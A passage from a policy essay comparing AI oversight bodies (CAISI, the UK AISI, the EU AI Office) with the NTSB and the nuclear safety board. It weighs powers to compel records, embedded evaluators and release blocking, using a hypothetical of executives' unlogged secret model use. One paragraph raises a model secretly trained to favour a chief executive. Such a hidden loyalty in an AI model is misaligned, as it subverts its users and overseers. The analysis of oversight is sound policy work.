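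A deadline for replying would have changed little by itself in the running case, because the safety team replied within six days. Its answer was false, perhaps because nobody on the team knew about the exempt accounts. A better rule would require a named senior executive to make inquiries and sign the answer, with a penalty for a false one. Anthropic proposed civil penalties for false statements in its June 2026 framework for federal law, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

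Ministers and cabinet secretaries could have a similar duty. If the law gave the Commerce Secretary seven days to approve or refuse a referral in writing, the department's lawyers could not hold on to CAISI's draft indefinitely. A refusal would also leave a document that a congressional committee could ask for later. Without the duty, the committee would have to prove that a delay was deliberate.

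### Would more power end the companies' candour?

People who want stronger institutes disagree about how much stronger they should be. One side argues that companies and governments ignore a body without power. In 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld new models from AISI, and CAISI had little influence on the decision to take Anthropic's models off the market. Charlie Bullock told Transformer that a modest budget increase would let CAISI do much the same work "maybe a little bit better".

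Opponents of added powers argue that they would end the openness that testing depends on. Developers lend AISI models with the safeguards removed, partly because AISI cannot punish them for what it finds. American pilots' reluctance to report to their own regulator gives this fear some basis. In *send them in*, a September 2026 essay, Leicht predicts that if government experts joined a developer's internal chat channel, "the channel would go quiet". But Leicht mostly blames the experts' unfamiliarity with the companies' culture, which better hiring could partly fix.

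Two American safety boards offer a test of this argument, because both can obtain information by law and neither can punish anyone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. When it sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations since 1967. That figure doesn't account for how hard the recommendations were to adopt, but it suggests that a body can get recommendations adopted without the power to impose penalties.

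Companies also keep cooperating with the NTSB. Aircraft makers and airlines lend it engineers, partly because they want to influence how it understands the accident. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part in these investigations and can penalise an airline over the same facts, so companies seem to remain candid even when an enforcer is present.

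But the power to demand records doesn't help if the records were never created. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Two months later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the 25 workers on the team responsible for such panels. Boeing supplied the names that day. The board also wanted the paperwork for the panel's removal in the factory, but Boeing believed that nobody had created any. An institute with a subpoena would have the same trouble getting usage logs if the chief executive's staff had switched off logging.

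The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, is a closer match in that it oversees secret work. It advises the Energy Secretary on safety at the sites that make and maintain American nuclear weapons and keeps resident inspectors at several of them. The Secretary must publicly accept or reject each of its recommendations, normally within 45 days.

The law originally entitled this board to "ready access" to the facilities, people and information it considered necessary. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that interpreted this narrowly. The order let officials withhold documents still under internal discussion and restricted the board's oversight of hazards that threatened only on-site workers. The board objected but could not penalize the department. Congress resolved the dispute in December 2019 by changing the law to require "prompt and unfettered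 access", and the department rewrote its order the following year.

A developer would probably contest the wording of an access law just as hard. If the law said "access to models", company lawyers could argue that it did not cover usage logs. A safer law would list the logs, the history of settings and interviews with staff. The institute would also need a judge who could rule within days, because the engineers have 30 days and the Energy Department's dispute took about 19 months to lead to a change in the law.

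The two boards make a good case that an institute could demand records without losing the companies' cooperation, as long as a different body imposed any penalties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a compatible view of reports of harm from AI, suggesting that existing regulators could act on many of the problems those reports uncover without new powers specific to AI.

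The comparison with aviation is weaker for testing before release. An airline cannot hide a crash or refuse an investigation, whereas a developer chooses when to show anyone a new model. Developers would probably be somewhat less open in informal conversations if the researcher on a weekly call could also issue a subpoena. An institute could reduce this problem by keeping testing voluntary and giving the power to demand records to a separate inquiry team, which would not tell the testers about its cases.

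Both boards also have more protection from politics than the institutes do. Each has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. This protection is incomplete, since President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Still, a president who wanted to suppress a warning would have to deal with several people appointed at different times, not just one acting head.

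### A power to demand records

With this power, AISI's inquiry team could get the history of the logging setting, the computing power each account used and the staff's messages about the work. After the developer's denial, the intake officer put the chance of misuse at about 53 per cent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a search would find evidence of misuse at 70 per cent of guilty companies, because the others had destroyed it, and something that looked like misuse at 2 per cent of innocent ones. An incriminating result would then raise the officer's estimate to about 98 per cent, and a clean one would lower it to about 26 per cent.

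The power to demand records could also hide the source better than a voluntary request does. The London engineer had AISI remove a request about changes to logging settings. If AISI demanded those records from every developer at irregular intervals, a company could not infer from a demand that somebody had complained.

A British power would be hardest to use against American companies, which could argue that their records are in California and outside AISI's reach. A company could also respond by withholding new models from AISI, although Anthropic did that even when AISI had no power. The law would be most effective against a developer with large British operations, such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

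Britain has no bill that could contain such a power. The King's Speech of May 2026, in which the government set out its planned laws, did not include an AI bill. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not say yes or no, but said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", and mentioned the rules on data protection, competition and equality. That approach works reasonably well when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, but it leaves a gap when the user is the developer's own chief executive, because no regulator is responsible for supervising how a developer uses its own models.

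The American bill that has advanced furthest would not give CAISI this power either. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law for five years under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

The 16 June draft rules out any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" for CAISI's director and keeps testing voluntary. It would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer explains that a procedural rule held the figure at $20 million.

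Some provisions of the draft would help an informant by letting CAISI's director publish evaluations, send assessments directly to the National Security Council and share information with similar institutes abroad. Having these rights in statute would make the director harder to silence, although the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director.

Other provisions could make CAISI a worse recipient. Under the draft, federal, state and local governments could not use information that a developer gave CAISI as a basis for regulating the developer's related activities. This would put the argument about candour into law. If CAISI had asked the developer about its logs and received the false denial, California's Attorney General might be unable to use that answer in a case under SB 53. The engineer's screenshots should fall outside the ban because the company did not supply them, but its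 lawyers could argue that an employee's copies are still the company's information.

The draft also exempts what developers send to CAISI from the Freedom of Information Act, but the exemption would not cover a report that an employee sends without the company's knowledge. Congress could fix both problems by adding one sentence that protects insiders' reports from disclosure and another that lets enforcers use them.

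The Commerce Secretary could also study whether CAISI needs more authority or should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. A move might reduce that conflict of interest, but the new department's head would still answer to the president.

### Evaluators inside the companies

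In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting such a team. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators had begun work there, and he made the idea one of five principles for legislation.

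This proposal fits the running case well. The developer promised to log internal use, and an evaluator checking this monthly could have found the exempt accounts without putting any engineer at risk. But the chief executive's staff could hide their accounts from the evaluator. "Employee-like" access might not help, since most employees cannot inspect the chief executive's accounts either. The evaluator would need the right to see the complete list of accounts and every exemption from logging.

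Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that the arrangement can work without government force. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also argues that the difference in pay would weaken the evaluators' independence. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects that an evaluator earning a fifth as much as the people at the next desk would eventually apply to join them. Karpf compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, an energy company whose accounts were misleading.

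Leicht shares the worry about capture but thinks it is worst while companies choose whether to have evaluators. Leicht argues that evaluators can be more adversarial once the government requires companies to have them, and that rotating staff between companies would help. Leicht prefers private evaluators to officials because the government lacks enough experts and because agencies are fighting over who controls AI policy. Another reason, a libertarian one, is to keep political officials out of the daily work of private companies.

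Leicht proposes that evaluators call a government official when they see an imminent danger. An evaluator who suspected the company's chief executive would then depend on the official who took the call. Several of the officials Leicht names work in the White House, so a call about a company with friends there could go wrong in the same ways as CAISI's referral. Leicht accepts that the plan leaves much to the discretion of whichever administration is in office.

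Employees might also find it easier to speak to an evaluator they see at lunch than to write to a government office. But those employees would need new legal protection first. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers reports to a government agency or to certain people within the company, and a private evaluator is probably neither.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI (Cybersecurity Dive). These developers would also have to report accidents to CAISI (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The draft would ban retaliation against whistleblowers and let federal and state authorities enforce the law together (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

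Under this draft, CAISI could tell every licensed auditor to check for accounts without logs, without revealing which company had prompted the instruction. But the auditors would assess protection against cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over a model. These subjects do not include a chief executive's secret use of a model that works as intended. Transformer also notes that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

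Congress is unlikely to pass the draft in this form. The draft would override many state AI laws, and Transformer says this all but ended its chances in the current Congress. Republican Chip Roy called that part a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. If a federal law displaced SB 53 without an equally strong replacement, the two engineers could no longer turn to California's Attorney General. Leicht reports that California has since adopted its own system of outside auditors.

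### A power to block training or release

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails mandatory tests. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft, and contrasts it with an OpenAI proposal from eight days earlier, whose evaluator could not block anything.

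Amodei's November plan extends the power to training. Parekh's newsletter commentary *AI* (2026) explains that a government agency could stop an internal training run, and that a qualified agency would hold back models whose abilities exceeded their safeguards. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on the most capable systems, but Parekh found no government role or means of enforcement in it.

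The power to block a release would not have helped much in the running case, because the three weeks of secret use were already over and staff could keep using an unreleased model. An institute could still use this power as leverage by refusing to approve the model until the company explained its missing logs. That would work, but only if the law let the institute consider internal conduct as well as test results.

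The power to delay a model's release would be much more useful against a secret loyalty. If an insider warned that somebody had trained a model to favour the chief executive, an agency could block the model's release and its sale to government offices until the company produced the training records.

The most useful of Amodei's principles here may be that developers should have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and share sensitive details of serious incidents with evaluators or regulators. If the assessment had to state who could use the model and how the company logged their use, the screenshots would contradict a signed document that the developer had to write before the three weeks began.

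A government could also turn this power against a company it dislikes. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That would help, but an agency whose head the president can dismiss would still face political pressure when applying it. Of all the added powers, this one most needs an independent board and a quick appeal to a court.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Karpf objected that the September version would make competitors adopt what Anthropic already does, and that an industry should not design its own oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules should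 not shield a company from lawsuits.

Karpf's charge of self-interest is a reason to examine the details of the powers but does not show that they are bad. Anthropic would be subject to them too, and a records power or an evaluator with full access would constrain its chief executive as much as any other developer's.

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders want an AI bill and could pass one, but that the White House may resist. Parekh also identifies the president's signature as a possible obstacle. A strong federal law therefore seems unlikely before 2029 unless an accident changes minds, which Bullock thinks it could do quickly.

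### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Office comes closest to an institute with all the added powers, because it combines technical staff, a channel for insiders and enforcement powers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which formally imposes the penalties. The table compares it with the two American boards.

| Power | NTSB | Nuclear safety board | EU AI Office |
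|---|---|---|---|
| Compel records | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, through a legal right of access | Yes, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses |
| Inspect | Accident sites and wreckage | Nuclear weapons sites | The model itself, including its source code |
| Penalise | No | No | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Stop | No | No | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |

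The Commission could start enforcing these rules against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, although developers have another year to bring models on sale before August 2025 into compliance. Neither the Commission nor the office appears to have announced a fine or a withdrawal order against a frontier developer. No published case seems to show the office acting on an insider's report, but a confidential channel could be working well without any public sign of it. Four months is too short to judge whether enforcement powers have made developers less open.

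Kodama and Chen describe several rules that fit leadership misuse better than California's do. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, requires developers to manage the risk of "harmful manipulation". That might cover a plan to use a model to manipulate directors or voters. Signatories must also protect their models against theft by insiders and give outside evaluators enough access, including to versions with minimal safeguards where these exist.

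The two engineers could use the office's online tool, but they would get little legal protection. The EU's whistleblowing rules cover employees whose contracts fall under EU law, so they probably don't cover either engineer. If their employer has signed the code, it has promised not to retaliate against anyone who tells a competent authority about such risks. That promise would help an engineer in an argument with the company, but it might not be enforceable in court.

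The office might also lack authority over this model. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The chief executive's staff were not obviously doing any of these, so the office could argue that the exception doesn't apply. The company would reply that it had not yet sold the model to anyone in Europe. A British or American law could avoid this argument by naming internal deployment.

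### The same 30 days with two changes

Suppose Parliament had made AISI a prescribed person and given a separate inquiry team the power to demand records but not to punish. The London engineer writes to AISI 30 days before the test. Two days later, the team sends every developer with staff in Britain one of the demands it issues at irregular intervals. It asks for all exemptions from usage logging in the past six months, with the approvals, and gives the companies a week to respond.

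The executive who must sign the developer's reply asks who changed the setting, and the safety team can no longer say it doesn't know. With 21 days left, AISI has a list that includes the chief executive's staff. If the company's lawyers approved the exemption and their approval refers to a merger, the officer can check its date and close the file, and the company never learns that anyone wrote to AISI. If nobody approved the exemption, the team demands the staff's messages. The Insolvency Service and California's Attorney General can then have the evidence almost two weeks earlier than they received the engineers' reports in the original case. AISI still has no record of what the staff asked the model to do, because logging was off.
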